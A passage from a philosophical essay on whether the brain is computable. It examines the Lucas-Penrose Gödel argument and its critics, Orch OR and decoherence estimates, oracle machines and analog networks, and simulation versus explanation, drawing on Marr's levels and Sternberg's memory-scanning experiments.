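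Finiteness would even remove the kind of uncomputability found in the spectral gap. A sealed, deterministic system with *N* states must return to an earlier state within *N* steps and then repeat the same cycle forever, so following it for *N* steps would reveal everything it will ever do. Borsten and Kim note that a computer with finite memory is strictly weaker than a Turing machine, however long it runs. But brains are not sealed, and a person with unlimited paper can do more than a person without it.

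One objection to this argument, from Borsten and Kim, is that the bound depends on conjectures about quantum gravity, so it is not an established fact about brains. Another is that a finite number of distinguishable states doesn't mean a finite number of quantum states, since a quantum system can combine its distinguishable states in continuously varying proportions. A computer could approximate those proportions to any stated accuracy, but the table would then be approximate too.

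A more serious objection, from Copeland, is that running the machine may be the only way to work out the table's entries. Gandy discussed a similar difficulty in a 1993 manuscript, which Copeland and Shagrir quote. Suppose that among the first million programs, the one that runs longest before halting takes *B* steps. Anyone who knew *B* could answer the halting question for all million by running each for *B* steps. Some Turing machine has the right value of *B* in its table, but no algorithm can find the right value for every such list of programs. Gandy suspected that anyone who designed an analogue machine to answer such questions correctly would already have to know a limit like *B*, though he offered this as a challenge rather than a proof.

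The brain's table might be just as hard to fill in. The Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, if true, would be more useful, because it implies that the brain could be simulated from a description of its physical state. The argument from finiteness proves less, and what it proves applies to everything of limited size, including a stomach or a stone.

Computability in this sense is such a weak condition that it tells us little about whether anyone could simulate a brain, which depends on computing resources. Storing 3 × 10⁴² bits at one bit per particle would take as much matter as thirty million billion brains, by Landgrebe and Smith's figure of 10²⁶ particles for a brain. A practical simulation would have to leave out almost all of that detail, and whether it could do so without losing what matters depends on how brains work.

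## Arguments that minds do what no algorithm can

Some philosophers and scientists reason in the opposite direction, from human abilities to physics. They argue that people can do something no Turing machine can, so the brain cannot be computable. The philosopher John Lucas set out the best-known argument of this kind in 1961, using a theorem that Gödel proved in 1931. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that if Lucas is right, the mind is not a computer and no machine can have all the cognitive abilities of a human being. His argument does not conflict with the Church-Turing thesis, because the thesis is about what people can calculate by rote, while Lucas and Penrose are interested in what people can see to be true by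 insight.

### Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to check any proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic is incomplete, which means some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in it.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a version for Turing machines that is easier to follow than the original. The logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, describes it as a variant of the usual proof that no program computes the halting function. It goes like this:

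1. Suppose that a program A looks for proofs that other programs run for ever. Given a program number *q* and an input *n*, A halts only if it finds a correct proof that program *q* never halts on *n*.
2. Running A on the pair (*n*, *n*) is a computation that starts from a single number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Let its number be *k*. Then program *k* halts on *n* exactly when A halts on (*n*, *n*).
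3. Now let *n* be *k*. Program *k* halts on *k* exactly when A halts on (*k*, *k*).
4. If A halted on (*k*, *k*), it would have found a correct proof that program *k* never halts on *k*. But by step 3, program *k* would have halted. So A never halts on (*k*, *k*).
5. Therefore program *k* never halts on *k*. This is true, and we have just proved it, but A will never find a proof.

Gödel's example is a statement G about whole numbers that he constructed to be true exactly when it has no proof in the system. If the system is consistent, G has no proof, so G is true.

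A consistent system can still prove false statements. Feferman's review gives the example of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, which together form a consistent system. But a consistent system cannot prove that a program runs for ever when it actually halts, because the system could also go through the program's steps and prove that it halts. The argument needs only statements that a program runs for ever, which Penrose calls *P-sentences*.

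Gödel also proved a second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The system can prove the conditional statement "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could prove its consistency as well, it could prove G.

### Lucas's argument against mechanism

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues from the theorem to the mind as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so everything the machine can produce as true has a proof in some formal system.
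2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So there is something a mind can do that the machine cannot. This applies to every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. A rule that added Gödel sentences endlessly would not help either, because the rule would have a finite description, so the machine that used it would still have a Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that makes random choices. If the machine may choose only among steps that do not lead to inconsistency, a formal system can describe everything the machine might do.

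Turing remarked in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replies that he doesn't have to. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first name a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. Similarly, every number has a larger one, though no number is larger than all the others. This reply answers Turing, but it means that Lucas has to recognise the truth of the Gödel sentence of any machine his opponent might name.

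### Do we know that our reasoning is consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that Lucas's kind of argument misapplies the theorem. A person can prove only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, the person must also know that the machine is consistent, and they are unlikely to know this if the machine is very complicated.

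Lucas answers that the machine is supposed to be a model of the mind, so it is consistent if we are. Putnam suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replies that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people reject most of the claims they consider. He compares our contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions, and says that when we notice a contradiction, we give up the assumption that led to it. Gödel's second theorem prevents a machine from proving its own consistency, but Lucas thinks a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

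People correct themselves, but this does not make them consistent at any particular time. As Lucas acknowledges, naive set theory was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. Correcting mistakes also doesn't require anything uncomputable. Imagine a program that starts by guessing that every other program runs for ever. It then runs them all, a few steps at a time, and changes its answer for any program that halts. For every program, it ends up with the right answer after at most one correction. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem is about systems that never withdraw what they have proved. However, nobody can tell, in general, whether the answer "runs for ever" is final.

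Penrose (1996), replying to nine commentaries on *Shadows of the Mind*, also accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but he is interested in what they could perceive in principle. He asks how purely computational beings could strive for a standard that lies beyond computation. The guessing program is a simple example of how they might, because it gradually approaches a set of answers that no program can give outright. Penrose could reply that a proof is better than an unrefuted guess. That is true of most proofs, but a proof is only as good as its axioms, and one reason to trust the axioms of set theory is that nobody has found a contradiction in them.

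### Can we know which formal system we are?

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) is willing to assume that our careful reasoning is *sound*, meaning that it leads only to truths. If a sound system F captures all our reasoning, Gödel's theorem implies that we cannot use that reasoning to establish F's consistency. Chalmers sees nothing paradoxical in this, because F might be as complex as a brain, and there is no reason to expect that people can determine whether such a complex system is consistent.

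Penrose argued that we could see F to be sound, because its axioms would be obviously true and we would not rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers objects that F need not resemble a system of logic. It could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". By a theorem of the logician William Craig, there is a set of axioms and rules that proves the same statements, but the rules might be as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could tell by looking at them that they were valid.

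If neuroscientists discovered F by studying brains, Chalmers replies, they would be using information from their senses in addition to the resources of F. There is no contradiction if F and outside information together can establish something that F alone cannot. The argument would work if we could find out by introspection which formal system we are, but Chalmers sees no reason to think we could.

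This leaves the weaker conclusion, which Penrose himself states and Chalmers accepts, that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they know to be sound. They may still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

### Gödel's either-or conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes. He concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A diophantine problem is the question of whether an equation has whole-number solutions. For example, *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2. If a consistent finite machine could prove everything that people can, its Gödel sentence would be a truth that people could never prove, and that sentence can be restated as a problem about an equation. The logician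 George Boolos advised caution even about this conclusion, because it isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

Gödel therefore left open the possibility of a theorem-proving machine that matches human mathematical insight but that no human could prove sound. He thought people might even discover such a machine by experiment. Penrose concedes that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. He argues that the machine's algorithm would have to deal with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and that such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. Selection for a general ability is plausible, but it does not support the claim that the ability is not computational, because an algorithm for general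 reasoning could also have uses that played no part in its evolution.

Feferman thinks a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen his view. He found a number of technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, though he doesn't think they undermine the argument by themselves. He is more impressed by how mathematicians find proofs. They use insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, rather than generating all possible proofs one after another, and Feferman wrote in 1995 that machines cannot share this kind of understanding. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published in Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, reported that an AI model at Anthropic had found a counterexample that settles this decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces,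 and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers. That is strong evidence against the claim that mathematical insight cannot be computed, but it does not affect the Gödel argument, which is about what a given system can never prove, however good it is at finding proofs.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. Chalmers thinks it much more interesting than the earlier one and regrets that most commentators missed it. In Penrose's restatement, a mathematician reasons like this:

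1. Suppose that F captures all the methods of proof available to me. In short, suppose that I am F.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. On this supposition, F together with the extra statement "I am F" is sound too. Call this larger system F′.
3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, which is exactly the kind of reasoning that F′ ought to include.
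5. So I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers replies that the contradiction comes from the assumption that we know our own methods to be sound. Take any reasoner that is completely certain of its own soundness, and let S be the sentence "this reasoner does not accept S". If the reasoner accepts S, then S is false. The reasoner can work this out, and since it is certain that it accepts no falsehoods, it concludes that it does not accept S. But that conclusion is S itself, so the reasoner has accepted S and is unsound. The derivation holds whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

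Penrose answers that the problem comes from letting the reasoner make claims about anything. He imagines a reasoner that announces only P-sentences, including all the true ones. It can privately trust its own soundness without contradiction, because S is not a P-sentence in its case, so it cannot announce S. No Turing machine could be this reasoner, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

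The reply shows that a reasoner that is not a program can coherently trust itself, but it doesn't show that people are such reasoners. A program can be sound and have a great deal of evidence that it is, as long as it isn't completely certain. Mathematicians can therefore say without contradiction that their methods are almost certainly sound, even if their brains are computers. Penrose's argument requires that they have a stronger kind of certainty and are right about it, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to believe this.

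### Why Penrose needs new physics

If Penrose is right about mathematicians, and their brains obey the laws of physics, then some physical process in their brains is not computable. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not seem to provide one, because neither quantum computers nor random outcomes help solve the halting problem. So showing that the brain is a quantum computer would not be enough to support Penrose's view.

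Penrose looks for the missing process in a gap in quantum theory. The theory allows a *superposition*, a state that combines several alternatives, such as a particle being in two places. Superpositions change smoothly and predictably according to one rule. But a measurement finds only one of the alternatives, and physicists use a different rule to calculate the probability of each. Penrose thinks the two rules are not really consistent. He proposes that a superposition of two arrangements of matter is also a superposition of two shapes of space and time, and that this superposition is unstable and collapses to one alternative by itself.

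Other physicists have made similar proposals in which the outcome of the collapse is random. Penrose wants the choice between the alternatives to be uncomputable instead. He does not have a theory of how this choice is made, and admits that he is at a disadvantage because the theory "has yet to be discovered".

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed these ideas into a theory of consciousness called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In this theory, the superpositions occur in *microtubules*, hollow tubes made of the protein tubulin that form part of a cell's scaffolding. Tubulin molecules can change shape, and in Orch OR many of them are in a superposition of shapes until the superposition collapses. According to Hameroff (1998), a non-computable factor in the structure of space and time influences the results, which are neither random nor completely determined.

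Penrose's argument might rule out even an uncomputable theory. He noticed that his reasoning works against oracle machines almost as well as against Turing machines, because oracle machines have a halting problem of their own. It also works against machines with an oracle for that problem, and so on. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, sees a hint of absurdity in this. If the argument excludes all these machines, it seems to depend on something other than the limits of Turing machines. Penrose suggests that human understanding might be different from any oracle machine. Copeland points out that some problems are too hard for Turing machines but easier than the halting problem, and these might be the kind of thing Penrose is looking for.

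### Decoherence in the brain

A superposition is useful to the brain only if it lasts long enough to affect something. When a stray molecule bounces off an object in a superposition of two places, it carries away information about where the object is, which destroys the superposition for all practical purposes. Physicists call this *decoherence*. Builders of quantum computers try to prevent it by isolating and cooling their machines, but the brain is warm and wet, so its molecules collide constantly.

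The physicist Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast decoherence would happen in neurons. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions pass through its membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all these ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside, about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision between an ion and a water molecule reveals the ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, so one collision involving any of the million ions is enough to destroy the superposition. Tegmark concluded that the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. He calculated about 10⁻¹³ seconds for disturbances travelling along microtubules.

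Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, reply that Orch OR does not involve superpositions of whole neurons firing, which they agree are unlikely. They also object that Tegmark's calculation for microtubules is not about their theory, because he assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In Orch OR, only the nuclei of atoms need to separate, by a distance about ten million times smaller. After correcting for this and for the electrical properties of tubulin, they calculate a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggest that energy supplied by the cell could protect the superposition, much as lasers avoid decoherence at room temperature, and that gel around the microtubules might help keep the surrounding water ordered. This would extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

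| Process | Time in seconds | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing | about 10⁻²⁰ | Tegmark |
| Superposition in a microtubule | about 10⁻¹³ | Tegmark |
| The same, with the properties assumed in Orch OR | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Hagan and colleagues |
| The same, with ordered water and gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Hagan and colleagues |
| Typical brain activity | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ | Tegmark |

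Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark did not model Orch OR exactly, but without the extra protection, the superposition lifetime they estimate is still too short for typical brain activity. The superposition must also last until it collapses by itself. They calculate that this takes about half a second for a billion tubulin molecules, which might be spread over a thousand neurons. Even their most favourable estimate of how long the superposition could last, a tenth of a second, is too short. Larger superpositions collapse sooner. One with five times as many molecules would collapse in about a tenth of a second, but the brain would have to protect it across roughly five thousand neurons.

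Penrose agreed in 1996 that it would be an extraordinary challenge to see how the brain could do this, and in particular how a superposition could extend from one neuron to the next. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by physicists, agreed with Tegmark that superpositions in the brain would disappear far too quickly to matter for thought. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) have since defended Orch OR against its critics and suggested that microtubule vibrations help to produce the rhythms that doctors record from the scalp. But even if superpositions in microtubules did last, showing that their collapse is uncomputable would still require the undiscovered theory.

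### Copeland's oracle-machine brain

Copeland thinks philosophers have overlooked two hypotheses: that the brain is an oracle machine, and that it is something an oracle machine can simulate but a Turing machine cannot. He argues, without relying on Gödel's theorem, that both are coherent and that only empirical research can settle whether either is true. He does not claim that the brain is an oracle machine or propose a neural mechanism that would act as the oracle.

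If the brain were an oracle machine, it could still work by applying a program to symbols, so a computational theory of mind could be true even if no Turing machine could simulate the brain. Copeland adds that Searle's best-known objection to computational theories would not apply. Searle imagines a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a program by hand, without understanding a word. But nobody can follow an oracle machine's program that way, because a person working by hand cannot do what the oracle does.

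Copeland is right that computational theories of mind need not be limited to Turing machines. But so far there is no evidence that the brain contains an oracle. A piece of brain tissue that acted as one would need some connection with the facts it supplied, such as which programs halt, and nobody has suggested what this connection could be. An oracle would also not explain any human ability, since people cannot reliably solve the halting problem.

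### Analog networks and noise

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described a more specific way for a brain-like system to compute what no Turing machine can. In papers from the 1990s, they studied networks with a fixed number of simple units. Each unit's activity is a number from 0 to 1. At every step, each unit multiplies the activities of the units connected to it by fixed *weights*, then adds the results and a constant. A total below 0 becomes 0, and a total above 1 becomes 1.

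If all the weights are rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers), these networks can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can. A unit's activity can store a row of symbols as digits, for instance 0.1101. Multiplying this by ten and subtracting the first digit removes the first symbol, leaving 0.101. Dividing 0.1101 by ten and adding 0.1 puts a new symbol in front, giving 0.11101. Two such numbers can represent the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of the scanner.

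If the weights can be any real numbers, a network can do more. One weight could be a decimal whose *n*th digit is 1 if program number *n* halts and 0 if it does not. The network copies the weight into a unit, shifts the digits *n* − 1 places to the left, and reads the first digit after the decimal point. Given enough time, a suitable network of this kind can compute any function from finite strings of symbols to yes or no. But the answers must already be in the weight, as they are in the imaginary rod whose length encodes the halting function.

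Real connections between neurons are not that precise. Suppose that one can read a weight only to within 1 percent of its range, so that there are about 100 distinguishable values. The amount of information in the weight is then

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits,

which is less than 7. It would be enough to store the answers to the halting problem for six programs. Storing the answers for a thousand programs in one weight would require a precision of one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A brain has many connections, but if each stores a few bits, the total is finite and some network with rational weights can do the same. Siegelmann and Sontag themselves proved that the number of digits that matter grows only in proportion to the number of steps the network has taken.

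Noise limits such a network even more. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any noise in the network's activities, however small, reduces its power to that of a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Their result applies to networks that must give reliable answers for inputs of every length. Maass and Sontag showed a year later that with some common types of noise, such as noise that follows a bell curve, a network cannot even reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0. At each step there is a small chance that noise will erase the network's memory of the first digit, and over enough steps it almost certainly will.

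These theorems rule out getting reliable uncomputable results from the endless digits of a noisy quantity. They do not imply that brains have poor memories. A laptop is subject to noise too, but its errors are so rare that they hardly matter during its lifetime. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to conscious AI, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note that brains do use analog quantities, such as the exact timing of nerve impulses in the sense of smell. They consider it an open question whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot. Researchers have not settled that question, but noise makes it unlikely that brains would do so through analog precision.

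### Can an algorithm judge what is relevant?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*, base their case on everyday life instead of mathematics. Before an organism can solve a problem, they argue, it has to work out what the problem is and what matters to it. In chess, the rules fix the possible positions and moves in advance. A person who smells smoke in a kitchen has no such list. The toaster, the neighbour's barbecue and the sleeping child upstairs may all be relevant, and the colour of the curtains probably isn't. They claim that all organisms, even bacteria, can judge relevance because they have to keep themselves alive. They conclude that no formal system can completely capture this ability, and that thinking is therefore not fundamentally computational.

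One reason to think that no algorithm can judge relevance is the threat of an infinite regress. If a rule determines which facts are relevant, something must determine whether that rule is relevant to the situation. If that is another rule, the same question arises again. The regress is a serious problem for anyone trying to write down all of common sense as explicit rules. It does not arise for a machine, though, because at some point the machine's construction determines what it does next. A Turing machine, for example, needs no further rule to select the relevant line of its table.

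The fact that nobody can state the rule also doesn't show that no Turing machine can make the judgements. A planet moves without following a rule, but a clerk can still calculate its position. The judgements of the person in the kitchen depend on the state of their brain and body and on what reaches their senses. If a Turing machine can simulate those physical processes, it can reproduce the judgements without containing any rule about smoke.

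*Escherichia coli* finds food by comparing the current concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tends to keep swimming in the same direction, and if not, it is more likely to tumble and set off in a new one. A short program can imitate this. Jaeger and colleagues could object that the programmer has already decided which chemicals matter, while the bacterium's ancestors had to discover this in the course of staying alive. This difference in how the two came to respond to those chemicals may be important for understanding life, but it does not show that the bacterium's behaviour is uncomputable.

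A weaker version of their claim is easier to accept. Nobody can list in advance everything that might become relevant to an organism, so no model with a fixed list of variables will be adequate in every situation. This is a good reason to doubt some models of cognition, but it does not rule out a Turing machine simulating the organism and its surroundings in more detail.

### Could anyone confirm a hypercomputer?

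If a brain or a laboratory device did compute an uncomputable function, it is not obvious how anyone would find out. Wolpert and Korbel mention recent suggestions that the physical versions of the Church-Turing thesis should be more about whether we could ever confirm that a system has such powers than about whether it has them.

Suppose the device with the two lights, green for programs that halt and red for programs that do not, is in a sealed box. We can check a green light by running the program until it stops, if we have enough time. A red light is harder to check, because a program that is still running after a century may still stop later and show that the box was wrong. Mathematicians can prove that some programs never halt, but the box would be most interesting for programs without such a proof.

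Even if a box always answered correctly whether a program halts, we would only ever have finitely many of its answers. Suppose it has answered for a thousand programs. An ordinary computer given only the number that halt could run all thousand side by side until that many had stopped, then conclude that the rest never will. The number is between 0 and 1,000, so it fits into 10 bits. A thousand correct answers are therefore compatible with an ordinary computer that holds those 10 bits and has a very long time to run.

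According to Penrose, the philosopher Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, used the argument from finite tables against him, which holds that a person's total output is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose replies that this reasoning would prevent scientists from drawing conclusions about any physical theory. Astronomers have finitely many observations of the planets, and a computer could print them all from a list, but that is no reason to doubt the law of gravity. He adds that a list of replies to every possible conversation would be exponentially larger than anything a person remembers, and that if it had to contain the right answers to hard mathematical questions, someone would have to know those answers to write it.

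Penrose is right that finite evidence can support a claim about infinitely many cases. If the box quickly gave correct answers to questions that people had thought of only after it was sealed, a stored list of answers would be a poor explanation. But the box might still contain a very good theorem-proving program that nobody had yet seen make a mistake, and the box's record alone could never rule this out.

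Confirmation that a device is a hypercomputer would probably have to come from a theory. Penrose compares this to the question of whether the world is deterministic. No single experiment can show that it is, but physicists can test a theory in other ways and then work out mathematically whether the theory is deterministic. Similarly, if a well-tested theory implied that a certain device computes the halting function, and the device had passed every test, it would be reasonable to believe that the device was a hypercomputer. No well-tested theory implies this about the brain or any device that people could build.

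People do not behave like the box either. Penrose himself says his argument does not imply that human insight could solve every case of the halting problem. Mathematicians have answered some questions of this kind and failed for centuries to answer others, and an ordinary computer could have the same mixed record.

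## The difference between simulating a brain and explaining it

Suppose that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, as it may well be able to. What this would teach us about the mind is still unclear, because it is easy to confuse three claims:

1. A computer can simulate the brain.
2. The brain computes.
3. The brain's computations explain the mind.

Forecasters simulate the weather every day, but nobody thinks a storm calculates where to go next. Similarly, a clerk can calculate how fast a stomach empties, but the stomach does no multiplication; its muscles squeeze the water out. In a simple model, a stomach holds 300 millilitres of water, and 5 percent of what is left flows out each minute. By multiplying by 0.95 repeatedly, the clerk finds that 285 millilitres remain after one minute and about 180 after ten.

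A system's computations may also fail to explain what we want to understand about it. The chip in a washing machine computes when to start the rinse, but the water and detergent explain why the clothes come out clean. The brain might use computation to control breathing while thought depends on something else. For this reason, Piccinini counts computationalism as true only if neural mechanisms perform computations and those computations explain mental capacities. He thinks we can find out whether it is true only by studying neural mechanisms.

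Scientists would need computer models of neurons whether or not neurons compute, so the success of these models does not by itself show that they do. For most equations that describe changing systems, no formula gives the system's state at any later time. Researchers therefore use a computer to work out the states one after another, either from the equations or by dividing the system into cells that follow simple rules, as in the Game of Life. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, include the success of computational modelling among their reasons for accepting the theory. It is a good reason if the program's steps correspond to steps in the brain, but not if the program only solves equations about the brain.

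### The triviality objection

One argument from simulation to computation is that every physical system computes its own next state, so the brain does too. Piccinini objects that this makes computationalism trivial, since what is true of every physical system cannot distinguish mental processes from others. *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation* (Piccinini, 2007) examines several versions of the idea that everything is a computing system. It concludes that only the strongest version matters to the philosophy of mind, and that only the most trivial versions are true.

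The best reply is that organs have jobs, and some of those jobs are to process information. A stomach's job is to digest food, which a simulated stomach doesn't do. A pocket calculator does its job if it gives the right answer, whatever it is made of. This reply fits Piccinini's approach. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, he treats computation as a topic within mechanistic explanation, in which the functions of a system's parts matter. If the brain's job is more like a calculator's than a stomach's, then the brain is a computing system in a sense that not everything is.

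The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a test for this in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* (2026). He estimates that about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the human central nervous system handle physical or chemical input and output, such as detecting light and making muscles contract. Most of these are the roughly 200 million cells of the retinas. He imagines removing the other 99.8 percent and connecting the remaining neurons by radio to a computer outside the body. He claims that with a fast enough computer and the right program, the person would be as competent as before, and as able to survive and reproduce. The same operation on a spleen would fail however good the program, and a computer cannot produce stomach acid or carry oxygen to the blood either.

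A reader objected that the brain seems harder to replace than other organs, since we already have artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps. But these devices move blood, filter it or deliver a hormone, and a computer with a radio link does none of that. The heart's natural pacemaker, a patch of tissue whose electrical signals set the heartbeat, does pass the test, because an electronic pacemaker can take over its job. That seems right, since its job is to send signals at the right time, but it also shows that an organ can pass without having anything to do with a mind. Byrnes has a good answer to the claim that everything computes, but to explain minds we also need to know what the brain computes and how.

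Byrnes cites the Church-Turing thesis to support the claim that a computer could take over from the brain. On its own, this would be the Church-Turing fallacy. His test requires further premises:

- *The brain's activity is computable*, at least as accurately as the person's abilities require. Byrnes also argues that neurons obey the ordinary laws of physics, which is a better reason to believe this.
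- *The radio link can carry everything that matters.* Byrnes acknowledges that the brain is also a gland and a sensor of the blood's concentration. He counts these functions as input and output, so the neurons that perform them would have to stay.
- *The computer answers in time.* The thesis puts no limit on the number of steps, but a person crossing a road cannot wait.

These premises would make the replacement possible. The conclusion that the brain itself computes also requires assuming that it produces the right signals by computing, because the test compares only inputs and outputs.

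Another reader complained that Byrnes never defines "algorithm", and asked whether a knotted wire that untangles because its surface repels itself is running one. The reader also pointed out that Byrnes's conclusion would still hold if the brain used a quantum method that was extremely slow on ordinary computers, and worried that people would think Byrnes had shown that brains work much like computers. Byrnes told a different commenter that by "algorithm" he means an information-processing task that a Turing machine could do.

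The complaint is fair, because an algorithm is a way of doing a task, not the task itself. The replacement test could show at most that a Turing machine can do the brain's task. Byrnes also expects future textbooks on algorithms to contain the principles that brains use to navigate and learn, just as books on optics contain the principles of the eye. This claim is more interesting, but the test doesn't support it.

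### Different algorithms for the same task

Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of 544 and 119, which is 17, in four divisions. One could also try 119, then 118, then 117 and so on until a number divides both, which takes 103 attempts. Both algorithms compute the same function, so the Church-Turing thesis gives no reason to prefer one as an account of how a person or machine found the answer.

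David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system like this. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) summarises them, and the table applies them to the example.

| Marr's level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers |
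| Algorithmic | What steps does it take, and how does it represent the information? | Euclid's method on decimal numerals, or trying one candidate after another |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | A clerk with a pencil, or the transistors in a chip |

Despite its name, the computational level describes only the problem a system solves, not the steps it takes to solve it. Two systems can be identical at this level and differ at both the algorithmic and implementation levels. But different algorithms often take different amounts of time, so an experimenter can sometimes distinguish them by timing the systems.

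The psychologist Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, applied this idea to memory. He showed students between one and six digits, one at a time. Two seconds after the last digit came a warning signal and then a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not, as fast as they could without making mistakes. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 percent of trials. At least three algorithms would give the right answers:

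- *All at once.* Compare the test digit with every remembered digit at the same time.
- *Stop at a match.* Compare it with one remembered digit after another, and stop on finding it.
- *Scan the whole list.* Compare it with one digit after another, and answer only after reaching the end.

If all the comparisons start and finish together, a longer list should take no more time. If people stop at a match, a list of six requires six comparisons when the test digit is absent but 3.5 on average when it is present. Each extra digit should then add half as much time to a "yes" answer as to a "no". If people always scan the whole list, each extra digit should add the same amount of time to both answers.

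Sternberg found that each extra digit added 37.9 milliseconds to a base time of about 397 milliseconds, so answers took about 625 milliseconds for a list of six. For lists of two to six digits, the increase was nearly the same for "yes" and "no". In another experiment, students used the same list for 180 trials in a row, and each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that people scan the whole list at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as they can say digits silently to themselves. He suggested that they continue after a match because checking for a match might be slow, so one check at the end would take less time than a check after every comparison.

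Later experiments have produced similar results. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* (2014) reports an average of 37 milliseconds per item in the visual studies it reviews. According to *Working memory load and search efficiency* (2026), the pattern also appears with faces and nature scenes, though psychologists have proposed other models of how people search memory.

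Sternberg noted that a steady increase does not by itself prove that people make the comparisons one by one. If all the comparisons start together but take varying amounts of time, the answer comes only when the slowest one finishes, and a longer list is likely to include a slower one. He calculated the most time this could add if the comparisons did not affect each other, but the measured increase was larger. However, the comparisons might affect each other. If six of them shared a fixed processing capacity, each might run at a sixth of its normal speed. They would all finish after 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, the same time a one-by-one scan would take.

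The experiment therefore ruled out some algorithms and left others. An explanation of the mind requires this kind of evidence, which the Church-Turing thesis could not have provided, since a Turing machine can carry out all three algorithms.

### What equivalence to a Turing machine leaves out

Some philosophers have argued that two systems with equivalent Turing machine descriptions have the same mental states. Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, objects that this equivalence ignores time. He imagines two systems that compute whether an approaching object is friend or foe, one in less than a second and the other in nearly ten minutes. They compute the same function, but the slow one may not survive long enough to answer.

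Eliasmith also argues that equivalence is nearly impossible to test in an unfamiliar system. Suppose someone builds the same simple adding machine twice, once in silicon and once with water pipes. Researchers who found them and described each one molecule by molecule would get different and enormously complicated tables. If the researchers could choose freely which physical conditions counted as states, they could probably match one of the adders to a machine built from a random table.

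The point about time is good, although a functional description of the mind could include how long each step takes. The matching problem is less serious than Eliasmith suggests. A good description also has to predict what would happen if someone changed the input or interfered with a part, and an accidental match would usually fail such tests.

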